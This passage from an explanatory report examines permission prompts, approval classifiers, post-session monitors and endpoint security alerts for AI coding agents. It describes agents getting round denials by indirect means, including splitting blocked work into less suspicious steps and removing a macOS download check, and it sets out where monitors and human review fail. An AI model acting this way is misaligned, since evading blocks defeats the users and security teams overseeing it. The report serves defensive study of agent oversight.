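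OpenAI's instructions to Codex are useful for telling acceptable retries from unacceptable ones. After a denial, the agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround or other indirect means. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must ask the user. Using a version of Python already on the machine would be allowed, but downloading the same installer with a different tool would break the rule, even though the file was genuine.

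A session-aware monitor could make the same comparison by checking what each attempt would achieve. It would need both the agent's log and the endpoint product's record of the block. Without both, the attempts might look like two unrelated downloads or an unexplained change of method.

A false alarm can also lead to more false alarms. Walsh, in *Context-sensitive defenses in Sophos Endpoint*, describes a protection mode that switches on when the product detects a live intruder. To give administrators time to remove the intruder, the mode blocks actions that are usually harmless but that attackers often abuse. If a persistent agent triggered the mode by mistake, it would block more of the agent's actions and give the agent more reasons to try other methods. This mode produced some of the blocks in Sophos's June data, but Sophos doesn't say whether agents had triggered it.

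### Asking the user

Users know what they wanted, so asking them should settle many doubtful cases, provided they read the question. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, without explaining the increase. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them concerned harmless actions.

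To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through an unnamed research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

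| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

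The study has several limitations. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. They knew they were being evaluated, though not what the study measured, which could have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about requests with unclear limits, where the classifier did much worse in AmPermBench. Anthropic also paid for the study and published it to support making its own product the default. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompts but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the commands.

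Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. This is the most important gap for false alarms, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different type of prompt. Some of the harmful requests looked innocent without the session's history. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asked to send a file built from the raw invoices.

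| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests refused, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 10 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 52 | 12 | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full history | 39 | 15 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 29 | 17 | 33.2 seconds |

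Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the linked version didn't help with violations that depended on several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30. The increase in refused legitimate requests could also be due to chance, but the linked version takes about twice as long as the short description. At 100 prompts a day, that would be about 55 minutes instead of 27.

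Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies used different tasks, but part of the gap is probably because the volunteers saw harmful requests more often. Half of their requests were harmful, which gave them a good reason to stay alert, and they had only twelve decisions to make. A developer who sees dozens of harmless prompts before a dangerous one is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

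People also did fairly well in another short test, where approving each action individually blocked at least as much overreach as automated review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Compared with rules that participants set in advance, individual approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach and automated review blocked 14.5 points more. The rules did poorly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when asked.

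Professional experience doesn't necessarily make people more attentive to prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't.

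Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. It attributes 80 of those to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that didn't explain what a command would do, with some overlap.

It makes sense to ask a person only when a mistake would be serious or the monitor lacks a particular fact. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a person when the monitor can't reach a verdict, and stating what evidence is missing. When they gave their monitor incomplete records and made it block every uncertain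 action, the agent completed 76.7% of its harmless tasks, versus 83.3% with full records.

### Reviewing the session afterwards

Reviewing a session after it ends doesn't interrupt anyone's work. OpenAI described such a monitor for its internal coding agents in March 2026. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the full session, including tool outputs and the agent's internal reasoning. It finishes its review within 30 minutes of the session's end, assigns a category and severity to suspicious behaviour, and alerts staff so they can investigate.

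A false alarm takes some of these investigators' time and exposes a colleague's session to them, but it doesn't delay the colleague's work. However, a real alarm may come too late. In the database example, the logs would already have left the company. OpenAI hopes to raise alarms sooner and perhaps eventually check actions before they run, but false alarms could then interrupt users.

Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many came from staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

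These counts give an alert rate, not a false-positive rate. If there were 20 million sessions, for example, 1,000 alerts would be 0.005% of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the alerts proved harmless, so the false-positive rate at moderate severity could be anywhere from zero to about the alert rate. The count also leaves out any less severe alerts.

The false-negative rate depends on how many harmful sessions the monitor missed, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure this confidently on real work. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees are most likely to report misbehaviour that is easy to notice. Any harmful session that both the monitor and employees missed would go uncounted.

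Reading the whole session can reveal why an agent misbehaved. In one case Tarre describes, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting the work into steps that each looked less suspicious. It then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but didn't eliminate them. Blocking one of the steps might have stopped the agent without revealing the cause.

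Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Some of the remaining sessions may have contained less severe harm or harm that the user had requested, so they weren't necessarily all false alarms. The difference between the modes could partly reflect the kinds of work people choose each mode for.

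### Retuning or silencing the rule

When analysts keep closing the same alert as harmless, they have a good reason to change the rule. Sophos expects to tune some rules to known agent behaviour, but thinks others should keep firing because the behaviour they detect is risky whether a person or an agent does it.

Tuning is most justified when a rule detects behavior that was suspicious only because intruders did it more often than anyone else. Sophos's old rule about PowerShell formatting is an example. Tightening it saves analysts time with little loss of detection, provided other rules still check what the commands do.

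Credential rules are different because even legitimate access can expose passwords. A missed theft also does more harm than a false block. A developer can usually recover from a false block by logging in personally or giving the agent a separate account, but someone who steals a password can use it until the company replaces it.

Leaving every credential rule unchanged would also be a mistake if analysts stopped reading the alerts as a result. A narrow exception can remove some false alarms, for example by exempting Claude Code when it reads its own login token but not when it reads any other keychain entry. Elastic recommends a similar separation for other alerts. Analysts can treat an agent starting other programs as background information until passwords, tunnels or persistence appear, but should keep alerts about those even when the agent is trusted.

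A broad exclusion turns off a rule for everything a trusted agent starts. The agent's own program may be genuine and signed by its vendor, but it can start shells and scripts that do almost anything. Excluding Claude Code this way could have hidden the poisoned LiteLLM update, which arrived during a legitimate session. In another case Elastic reviewed, Claude Code was running without permission prompts when it downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to remove the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files. Elastic doesn't establish whether the task was legitimate, and with a broad exclusion an analyst might never have known to check. Even the narrower exceptions in Canale's simulation hid some attacks.

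The person operating a well-known agent may also be an attacker. The Hacker News reports that Sophos found someone using AI agents to build malware and test it against endpoint products, with one agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to coordinate the work. This was development work, so an exclusion on a victim's computer wouldn't have affected it.

Users often create broad exclusions to avoid prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. These included 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules allowed nearly as much by approving every script in a language such as Python. OpenAI advises Codex users to approve specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and to adjust the sandbox if it blocks too much routine work.

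Alerts that an analyst has investigated and closed with a recorded reason are a better basis for exclusions than what users usually approve, because the reason also shows how narrow the exclusion can be. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than a real preference. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so a system that learned from their answers would treat most of those commands as acceptable.
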